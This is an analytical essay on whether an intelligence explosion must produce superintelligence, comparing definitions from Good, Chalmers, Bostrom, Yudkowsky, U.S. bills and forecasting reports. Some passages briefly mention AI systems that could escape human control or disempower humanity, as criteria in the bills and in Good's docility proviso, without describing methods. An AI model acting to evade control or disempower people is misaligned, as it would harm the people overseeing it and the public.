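# Does an intelligence explosion entail superintelligence?

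## Good's argument and the question it leaves open

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Many writers assume that an intelligence explosion guarantees superintelligence. They may be right, but they are inferring how far progress will go from how it happens. That inference is not part of Good's argument, which made the term "intelligence explosion" famous.

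### The argument of 1965

The British statistician I. J. Good put the argument forward in talks in 1962 and 1963 and then in print. Most of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, concerns how a brain-like machine might store memories and meanings. The argument itself takes up a few sentences near the start. It begins with a definition: an ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The steps are these:

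1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

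Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument leaves out a step. A machine that surpasses human engineers can design better machines than they can, but an explosion requires it to design machines better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). Human engineers built the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is at most as intelligent as the best machine humans can design. It can improve on the best human design, so it can build a machine more intelligent than itself. That successor is an even better designer, and the same reasoning applies to it. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

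This reasoning doesn't establish how much more intelligent each machine is than the one that designed it. The difference could be large or tiny. This hardly matters in Good's version, because the sequence starts with a machine that already far surpasses any human intellectually.

### Which comes first

Good's ultraintelligent machine would count as superintelligent when first switched on, before it had designed anything. Good concludes that people will build this machine and that it "will lead to" the explosion, so a reader who grants his explosion has already granted superintelligence. Even if the second machine took a century to design, or the improvements stopped after two rounds, the first machine would still be far more intelligent than any human.

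Good expected that first machine to come mostly from engineering and money. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television in 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would not be worth building, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a poor investment, but thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one at all, they could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". On this account, people reach superintelligence by buying a bigger machine, very likely a large artificial neural network that they teach through reward and punishment, and self-improvement starts only afterwards.

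Six years earlier, Good had given the steps in a different order, with exceedingly good machines resulting from the explosion. This early form of the argument appears on the last page of Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture that IBM sponsored in December 1958. The process starts with a machine that is merely "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People use it to design a better machine, and at that point an explosion "will clearly occur". Good did not specify how good is good enough, but the lecture suggests that no mechanical brain will be of much use until it is near a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

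Later writers tend to quote Good's 1965 passage but follow the order of his 1959 argument. Chalmers starts with a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by however small a margin, and argues that it would lead to one that is far more intelligent. He adds that the process could in principle start below human level, with any system that can improve itself or design better successors.

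More recent work often starts instead from AI that can do a single occupation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers systems that can do all AI research and development, and could stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. According to the report, some researchers expect these systems to set off a feedback loop that ends in "significantly superhuman AI". The definition doesn't require the starting system to be superhuman at anything, and it allows for one that is competent at machine-learning engineering but mediocre at law.

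With a lower starting point, the argument no longer requires someone to build a superintelligent machine first, and the systems it does require look much more like ones that AI companies are already trying to build. But in the 1965 version, the machine that starts the explosion is already superintelligent. In the later versions it starts below that level, possibly far below, and whether the explosion reaches superintelligence depends heavily on how large the steps are and how many occur before something stops them. Superintelligence is now a predicted result of the explosion rather than its cause, so the prediction needs a separate argument.

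### Growing fast and getting far

The later versions connect a process with a level of ability. The term "intelligence explosion" describes how ability grows and what drives the growth, while superintelligence is a level that ability may or may not reach.

Audio feedback shows the difference between whether growth feeds on itself and how far it goes. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint noise, the speaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks up the louder noise, until the sound becomes a howl. The howl stops getting louder when the amplifier has no more power to give. A toy amplifier and a stadium amplifier can therefore both produce runaway feedback but reach very different volumes, and someone who heard only the first instant of the howl could not tell which one was in the room.

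Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, also uses the microphone as an example of feedback, and it allows that growth in AI could level off in a similar way. A formula that rises without limit might fit the early part of an intelligence explosion very well, then fit increasingly badly as ability nears some upper bound. The levelling off matters a great deal if that bound is close to the starting point, but makes little practical difference if it is many orders of magnitude higher.

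*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model that separates self-amplification from the level of intelligence it reaches. Self-amplification begins when a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it, which does not require any particular level of intelligence. Superintelligence is a separate threshold that the modeller places on a scale of ability. Burtsev sets the limit of a given research paradigm at 1 and the threshold for superintelligence at 0.8, a choice that the paper describes as illustrative. If the threshold were 1.2, the same equations would produce the same acceleration, but AI would never reach superintelligence unless a scientific advance moved the limit. The model therefore does not establish whether self-amplifying progress ends in superintelligence,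 because that depends on the threshold and the limit, both of which the modeller has to supply.

### AI that helps to build AI

The mechanism behind an intelligence explosion is called recursive self-improvement. AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The improvement is recursive because it extends to the ability to make further improvements. A chess program that gets better at chess does not get better at writing chess programs, so its improvement is not recursive. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process that it drives, and the "singularity", a word with several other uses, as the supposed end state.

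For Burtsev, the "self" in the name is a whole research system, including the AI models, the computers, the tests and often the human researchers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. AI agents already write and debug code for new AI systems, propose and run experiments, analyse the results and reproduce published papers. Researchers have also used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. People still choose many of the questions and check much of the work.

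Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion. The term is usually used broadly, and Forethought's study of explosion dynamics applies it even where humans do almost all of the work or the gains soon fade. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds that some version of the self-improvement loop already operates today, but that a software-driven explosion would require much more. The loop would have to keep AI progress accelerating even if the supply of computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. A survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), adds that systems may get better at improving AI for a few generations without any lasting acceleration. An argument that today's self-improvement will lead to superintelligence therefore has to show both that it will become an explosion and that the explosion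 will produce superintelligence.

### The claim itself

The second gap is the subject here, and the claim that spans it is a conditional:

*If there is an intelligence explosion, there will be superintelligence.*

Here, "intelligence explosion" means only the self-reinforcing acceleration of intelligence. Some writers, including Chalmers in a reply to critics of his 2010 article, define the term to include reaching superintelligence, so for them an intelligence explosion entails superintelligence by definition.

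People who assert the conditional also generally mean that the explosion itself brings AI to superintelligence. Suppose an explosion died away at about the level of a good human researcher, and engineers reached superintelligence sixty years later through slow, ordinary work. The conditional would be literally true, but hardly anyone who asserts it has such a history in mind.

Some people who claim that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence mean it as a strict entailment, so that an explosion without superintelligence is impossible. One coherent description of such an explosion would refute this claim. Others mean only to forecast that an explosion in the actual world would produce superintelligence. Rejecting the forecast requires reasons to think that real AI research would hit a limit before reaching superintelligence, because a merely possible counterexample doesn't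 count against it.

The conditional says that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence, not that an explosion will happen. Many sceptics doubt that one will. Some expect progress to wait on the slow physical work of designing and making computer chips, as Forethought's report on AI research automation explains. Others point to the computing power that experiments need. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. If it cannot, there may never be an explosion, but that would not refute the conditional. A shortage would count against the conditional only if it took hold after the acceleration had begun and ended it below superintelligence.

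The conditional also differs from the claim that superintelligence will arrive by some route. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: recursive improvement, making existing kinds of systems larger, finding new approaches to AI, and combining many AI agents into a collective. Good's doubled budget of 1965 is an early example of making systems larger. Someone could therefore be confident that superintelligence is coming, expect it to come from larger systems, and still think that a feedback loop in AI research would stall early.

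Denying that superintelligence will ever arrive does not refute the conditional either, because someone who expects no intelligence explosion can consistently accept both. To reject the conditional as a forecast, someone must believe that an explosion, if it came, could leave AI short of superintelligence.

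## What would count as superintelligence

Whether an intelligence explosion could end short of superintelligence depends partly on how superintelligence is defined, and definitions set very different thresholds. Under the weakest, an AI system qualifies if it matches people at a broad range of tasks. The strongest exclude even a machine that is better than every living scientist, if it is only slightly better.

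### Definitions from philosophy

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is far above human level. He suggests that this means at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The gap between AI+ and AI++ is large. A machine slightly more intelligent than any person would be AI+, and it might transform science. If AI++ is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, it would do intellectual work that people could not do however long they tried, just as no mouse can write a contract or prove a theorem.

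Chalmers stipulates that intelligence depends on behaviour alone, so a machine with superintelligent outputs counts whether or not it is conscious. He also stipulates that speed is separate from intelligence, so a machine that only becomes faster has not become more intelligent.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) put more weight on breadth. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom excluded them because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific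 community.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, words the definition in two other ways. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a passage in which superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, such as arithmetic and chess.

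The book also describes three forms a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter, compares them to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. It is especially good at work that its members can divide up and do in parallel.
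- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the things they can do.

Bostrom thinks that the three forms would be good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually produce the others and so accomplish the same things. His prediction is about what fast or numerous minds would eventually build, so it doesn't imply that a fast human mind is already a better one.

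### Definitions in proposed laws

American legislators have set lower thresholds. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme for advanced AI within the Department of Energy. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

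- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

Under the bill's last requirement, an AI system that far outdid every human at every task would not count as superintelligent if it could not change itself and nobody could easily give it that ability.

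A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence altogether, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the U.S. government.

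A low threshold makes some sense in a ban, because a law that applied only to machines far beyond human control would apply too late. But the wording about a broad range of tasks describes what many people would call human-level AI. Read literally, it might already cover today's general-purpose AI models.

### Where the definitions differ

These definitions differ in how broad the ability must be. Good required his ultraintelligent machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities. Bostrom requires practically every field or virtually all domains of interest, the 2025 bill requires most domains, and the 2026 bill requires only a broad range.

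Good's "all" is probably too strict, because a system can be overwhelmingly better than people at something and still make mistakes that they would not. No human can beat the chess program Stockfish, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that it misjudged. White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish judged that White was clearly winning. If Stockfish isn't better than people at every part of chess, a machine is unlikely ever to be better than them at every part of everything. A usable definition has to allow for some weaknesses, and none of these definitions specifies how many.

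The definitions also require different margins over human performance. Under both bills, matching it is enough. A definition in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* requires a system to exceed the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, but not by any particular amount, which makes it a broad version of AI+. Bostrom's "much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" require a substantial but unspecified margin, and Chalmers's comparison with a mouse requires an enormous one.

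It is less clear whom the machine has to surpass. Chalmers compares it with the single most intelligent human. Bostrom refers to the best human brains in every field, which could mean a different person for each field: the best physicist for physics, the best novelist for fiction. A machine that only equalled the leading specialist in every field would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, but it would not surpass any of those specialists in their own field.

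Requiring a machine to outperform all of humanity working together would set a much higher standard. An AI system could be a better physicist than anyone on the Manhattan Project and still achieve far less than the project did. Bostrom's collective form comes closest to this standard, because "any existing cognitive system" plausibly includes large organisations. The bills refer only to "human" performance, which could mean the performance of an average person, an expert or the best person in the world.

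Finally, the definitions differ on whether speed and numbers count. Chalmers excluded speed in his 2010 article, but in his reply to critics he argued that machines could come very close to AI++ through speed and numbers alone, even if human thinking were already near the best that any algorithm could achieve. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as people are above mice.

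That example would require hundreds of minds to each think about 158 million times as fast as a person, because there are about 158 million seconds in five years. Chalmers also agreed with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter that it is hard to draw a boundary between becoming faster and becoming more intelligent. He answered that people can distinguish gains in speed from improvements in algorithms reasonably well, and can then stipulate which to call gains in intelligence.

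### Four hard cases

Chess engines are the oldest example of machines that outperform every human at an intellectual task. Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and that a phone app can now play at grandmaster level. But chess engines only play chess, so they do not meet any of the definitions above.

Mathematics provides a harder case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He said he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of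 an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed the steps were valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude therefore did not work alone, and it is also a general-purpose model. The system that is hard to classify is a hypothetical, more lopsided one that proves theorems of this importance without help but cannot reliably arrange a meeting or check an expense claim.

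The other two cases are a million AI copies of one good researcher and a single human-level mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person.

| Case | AI+ | AI++ | Bostrom's "virtually all domains" | Bostrom's three forms | 2025 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | None | No | No |
| Theorem-prover that fails at office work | Depends on the measure | Unlikely | No | Quality, on a loose reading | No | Arguable |
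| A million copies of one good researcher | Only if the group counts as one system | Unlikely, even as one system | Doubtful | Collective, if they coordinate well | If able to act autonomously and modify themselves | Yes |
| One human-level mind, a thousand times faster | No | No | Doubtful | Speed | If able to act autonomously and modify itself | Yes |

*Superintelligence 5* describes the quality form of superintelligence as doing something that people have failed to do in practice, and the theorem-prover can do that. But Bostrom's general definition requires breadth, and office work is a large part of what people use their minds for. Whether the system is AI+ depends on how a measure of overall intelligence weights brilliance at mathematics against incompetence elsewhere.

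Each of the million researchers is only as intelligent as the original, so they are AI+ only if a group can count as one system. Even if it can, they have to work together well enough to count as one, and they all start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

The fast mind could do a year's thinking in under nine hours and a fifty-year career's worth in about eighteen days. It would outperform people at almost anything with a deadline. But it might never solve a problem that the same mind could not solve at normal speed with unlimited time. Whether it greatly exceeds human performance depends on whether performance means the amount of work done in an hour or the difficulty of the hardest problem solved. It is far slower than the being Chalmers imagined, since it would need almost two days to do five years of thinking.

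Under the 2026 bill, an AI's speed and the number of copies don't affect whether it counts as superintelligence. A single AI copy of a good researcher, running at normal speed, would qualify because it would match people at a broad range of tasks.

### Is there one thing to exceed?

The theorem-prover's uncertain status raises a more basic objection. Most of these definitions assume that AI systems and people can be more or less intelligent overall, but intelligence may not be a single property.

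Chalmers takes this objection seriously. Many psychologists believe that people have a general intelligence, often called *g*, that correlates with many mental abilities. Others think that *g* is a statistical artefact. Even if it is real, the correlations may not carry over to machines. A person who can prove difficult theorems can nearly always learn to file an expense claim, but an AI system could easily be able to do the first and not the second.

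The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry, arguing that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so it would still matter enormously if machines far exceeded humans on it. He added that his argument might also work with a less anthropocentric measure that humans had not devised.

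The reply about what people care about seems right to me as a point about definitions. It shows that a human-centred threshold is worth having, but leaves open whether machines will cross it.

Bostrom's "domains of interest" is openly human-centred in the same way. The reply about other measures is weaker because Chalmers gives no example of one.

Chalmers also shows that his argument can do without the word "intelligence". It can refer instead to systems that far exceed human levels of particular abilities, such as programming or a specific kind of reasoning. This avoids the question of what intelligence is, but not the question of breadth, because anyone who calls a system superintelligent still has to specify which of its abilities, and how many, are far above human level. Chalmers accepts that abilities may not rise together. He thinks that intelligence, depending on how people measure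 it, might correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom.

### A ranking does not fix a scale

Even if everyone agreed on what intelligence is and could rank every person, animal and machine by it, they would still not know how to assign numbers to the ranking, according to Forethought's study of explosion dynamics. They would know that one system is more intelligent than another, but not by how much.

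Chess ratings show the problem in a field where hardly anyone disputes the ranking. Players have Elo ratings, which researchers also use for chess programs. Behind the ratings is a simpler quantity called strength: if one player has ten times the strength of another, the odds of winning are ten to one. Elo is the logarithm of strength, with some constants added. In the usual version, leaving aside a constant factor,

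strength = 10^(Elo rating / 400)

so every 400 points multiply strength by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in Elo. Over the same period its strength grows by about 78 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. After eight years it has gained 800 points and become a hundred times as strong. Both descriptions fit exactly the same games, and nothing in the results makes one of them the true rate of progress.

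This matters for any definition that includes a margin. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on an invented scale and the most intelligent human scores 100. The human is 99 points above the mouse, so a machine would have to score 199 to be equally far above the human. If we replace each score with its base-10 logarithm, the mouse scores 0, the human scores 2, and the machine needs 4, which corresponds to 10,000 on the original scale. Two people could therefore agree on the ranking of every possible system and on Chalmers's definition of AI++, and still disagree about whether a machine that scores 500 on the original scale is superintelligent.

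AI+ doesn't have this problem, because it only requires a machine to rank above the most intelligent human. Chalmers recognises the difficulty for AI++ and restricts his argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence well enough, which rules out some perverse scales. But people are much surer that a human is more intelligent than a mouse than they are about how many times more intelligent, so several quite different scales may meet this restriction.

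### What each definition requires of an explosion

Under the 2026 bill's definition, an intelligence explosion almost trivially entails superintelligence. If the explosion starts with AI that can replace any remote researcher at an AI company, that AI is already close to superintelligence and may already qualify. The 2025 bill requires somewhat more breadth and independence, but no ability beyond the human level.

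AI+ is a little more demanding. If the explosion starts with a machine that is already more intelligent than any human, as in Chalmers's version, this standard is met before any self-improvement takes place. If it starts lower, the machines only have to become slightly more intelligent than the best human. Cheaper and faster computing might be enough to produce Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence, even if no individual mind became more capable.

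Bostrom's general definition requires much more. Self-improvement has to produce a large advantage over people that extends beyond AI research to fields such as law, politics and friendship, where better programming may not help much. AI++ requires an even larger advantage that does not come from speed.

This report uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, which is closest to Bostrom's general definition. This is a higher standard than AI+ or either bill sets, but it doesn't necessarily require a gap as large as the one between a human and a mouse. If an intelligence explosion stalled with machines slightly better than the best human researchers, it would have produced AI+ but not superintelligence in this sense.

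## When the link holds by definition, and why the two are confused

Writers disagree about how to define both superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. Some define an intelligence explosion only by how AI progress speeds up, while others also require progress to reach a certain level.

### Definitions with and without an end level

In his reply to critics, Chalmers defined an intelligence explosion as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that this will happen, but he describes an equally demanding explosion, in which self-improving artificial agents quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. To show how large that increase is, he points out that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year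 would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) is concerned with an explosion from human-level general intelligence, which it calls 1H, to somewhere between 100H and 1,000H. Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a century-long climb as "an explosion of sorts". They also remark that Good's notion "had more to do with the explosion's beginning than its end", because he never argued that improvement would continue without limit. They take Good's starting machine to be about as intelligent as a person, but the machine that sets off the explosion Good described in 1965 is already far more intelligent than any human.

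An end level guarantees superintelligence only if reaching it requires superintelligence. To illustrate a 1,000H world, Loosemore and Goertzel imagine AI scientists who go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, and they assume for the moment that the whole factor of 1,000 is speed of thought. A human-level mind running a thousand times faster would therefore reach their target, but it is doubtful that such a mind would be superintelligent. Elsewhere in the essay they require the potential to create systems as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches, and speed alone is much less likely to meet that requirement.

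Recent technical work mostly defines an intelligence explosion without specifying the level of intelligence it reaches. Tadepalli defines a software-driven explosion as an acceleration that sustains itself without more computing power or researchers. In his model, every 1 per cent improvement in AI technology must raise the growth rate by at least some fixed fraction of 1 per cent, which rules out a temporary spurt. The technology must also improve without limit, but its level has no natural units, so no point on the scale corresponds to the best human's ability or to a level far above it.

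Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. They treat superhuman AI as a likely effect of the explosion, not as part of its definition, and note that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it does so generally. Whether an explosion so defined produces superintelligence depends on whether those years of advances would have produced it at the ordinary pace.

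Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and gave them a definition of an intelligence explosion that also doesn't specify how capable the AI must become. Under this definition, AI develops more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself without human help.

The omission matters in practice in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses "intelligence explosion" for very fast progress driven by AI that builds better AI, whether through better software alone or through better chips and more chip factories as well. In a scenario it calls "bumpy", software improves rapidly but slows down after effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) has grown by about three orders of magnitude.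 Better chips and more factories later restart the acceleration. Forethought calls the initial burst an intelligence explosion, even though significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and a lot of industrial construction.

| Source | What has to happen | How fast | End level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones | Rapidly | Superintelligence |
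| Thorstad | Self-improving agents gain general intelligence | At an accelerating rate, for a sustained period | Orders of magnitude above the average human |
| Loosemore and Goertzel | Human-level AI creates more intelligent AI | Even a century would do | 100 to 1,000 times the human level |
| Tadepalli | AI progress feeds back into AI research, with computing power and staff fixed | At a growth rate that keeps rising | None |
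| Chan and colleagues | AI accelerates AI progress | Years of advances in months or less | None |
| Field and colleagues | AI develops AI that develops better AI | Exponentially | None |
| Forethought | AI designs and builds more capable AI | Very fast | None |

The same events can count as an explosion under one of these definitions but not another. If AI took a century to climb to 1,000H, Loosemore and Goertzel would call it an explosion, but it might never be fast enough to meet Chan and colleagues' definition. A burst that packed five years of research into six months and then stopped could meet Chan and colleagues' definition without reaching anyone's end level.

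### True but empty

On Chalmers's or Thorstad's definition, if there is an intelligence explosion, there must be superintelligence, just as anyone who has climbed Everest must have reached the summit. Neither definition helps us predict whether AI will reach superintelligence.

Under this definition, the uncertainty about whether an explosion would lead to superintelligence becomes uncertainty about whether an explosion will happen at all. This second question is harder than whether AI progress will start to feed on itself, because the answer also depends on whether progress continues all the way to superintelligence. Suppose AI progress became ten times as fast next year. That would settle a great deal for Chan and colleagues. But under Chalmers's definition, nobody could yet say that an intelligence explosion was under way, because it would still be unclear whether the acceleration would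 last until superintelligence.

Chalmers argues for superintelligence from separate premises about what each generation of AI could build, not from the definition alone. The definition just names the result. Confusion starts when other people use that name for something that may not lead to superintelligence.

### The word "singularity"

Chalmers treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for one thing. Field and colleagues found that the researchers they interviewed, at AI companies, universities and elsewhere, also used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research.

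"Singularity" has a longer and messier history than the other terms. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, said that ever-accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" in human history. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but objects that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge holds that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

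Vinge did not tie that superhumanity to self-improving AI. Superhuman intelligence might also come from large computer networks, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the human brain. However it arose, he expected it to greatly speed up progress, so the superhuman minds come before the runaway, as they do in Good's article. But later in the same essay, when he imagines a future in which computers stop improving and never "wake up", he says it would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity", which makes the essence a process rather than a level of intelligence.

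By 2007 the word had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, tried to sort them out. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he complained that people were mashing three schools of thought into "Singularity paste":

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so it changes faster and faster. Yudkowsky associates this view with the inventor Ray Kurzweil.
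- **Event horizon.** Technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than ours, and the future will become much stranger. This is Vinge's view.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Minds more intelligent than any existing human can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still. Yudkowsky names Good and himself as advocates.

He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, nobody can both predict the date of each new technology from smooth curves and hold that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

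The core claim about an intelligence explosion is only that there is positive feedback. The strong claim adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process creates superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. Someone could accept the core claim and doubt the strong one, but Yudkowsky uses "intelligence explosion" for both. In a longer paper, he described the explosion as "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment", which doesn't specify a final level of intelligence.

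### Models with a single variable

Mathematicians use "singularity" in yet another sense, and it is easy to mistake for the others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, gives a common equation for recursive self-improvement:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of the AI's capability, t is time, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly greater capability speeds up further gains. If r is greater than 1, A passes every finite level before a fixed date. The model has a singularity on that date, which means only that the curve becomes vertical.

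If r = 2, A starts at 1, and k is set so that the singularity comes after two years, then A reaches ten times its starting value after 21.6 months and a hundred times after about 23.8 months. It reaches a thousand times its starting value less than a day before the two years are up. A modeller who uses this equation doesn't have to decide what counts as superintelligence, because the curve crosses any threshold she might choose, and it crosses all high thresholds at almost the same time. In the model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence similarly grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months, about three days later.

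In such a model, the conditional depends on what A measures, although it looks like a mathematical fact. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes. A machine that sorts letters with 99 per cent accuracy sorts about a hundred for every mistake. At 99.9 per cent it sorts about a thousand, and at 100 per cent it never makes a mistake, so the number is infinite. If the machine reached perfect accuracy next March, a graph of letters per mistake would have a singularity then, even though the machine would still only sort letters. A graph of its accuracy would rise to 100 per cent and have no singularity.

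Many recent models use A for the efficiency of AI research labour, not for intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion and says that an actual intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled. Tadepalli similarly objects that putting all research ability into one number implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that implication is false, total research labour can rise without AI matching the best researchers, let alone surpassing them.

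### Scenarios that tell one story

Stories about the future of AI often put automated research and superintelligence close together. The best-known, *AI 2027*, is subtitled *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. It forecasts a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and artificial superintelligence within months of one another in 2027, so a reader may well remember the three as a single event.

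AI 2027's supporting *Takeoff Forecast* treats a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence as separate milestones. It defines the first as a system that is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and the second as one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the AI 2027 story, they arrive in November and December 2027. But the forecast estimates that human researchers, improving only software and without help from AI, would need 95 years to get from the first to the second, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.4 years to a million years.

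The gap shrinks to months because the forecast also predicts that superintelligent AI researchers will make AI research progress 250 times as fast, rising to 2,000 times by the time AI is superintelligent. At 250 times the human pace, 95 years of work takes about four and a half months. A million years of work takes 4,000 years at that pace, and would take 500 years even at 2,000 times the human pace. The forecast's range therefore includes futures in which AI research is hundreds of times faster but superintelligence is still centuries away, unless something other than software progress closes the gap.

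AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, also counts superintelligence as a separate milestone. It forecasts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did.

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, has a chapter titled "From AGI to Superintelligence: the Intelligence Explosion", according to the abstract for his talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, so the title uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the whole process of getting from that level to superintelligence. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, the chapter describes how AGI leads "quickly and inevitably" to superintelligence, and argues that this requires automating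 only AI research, not every kind of work.

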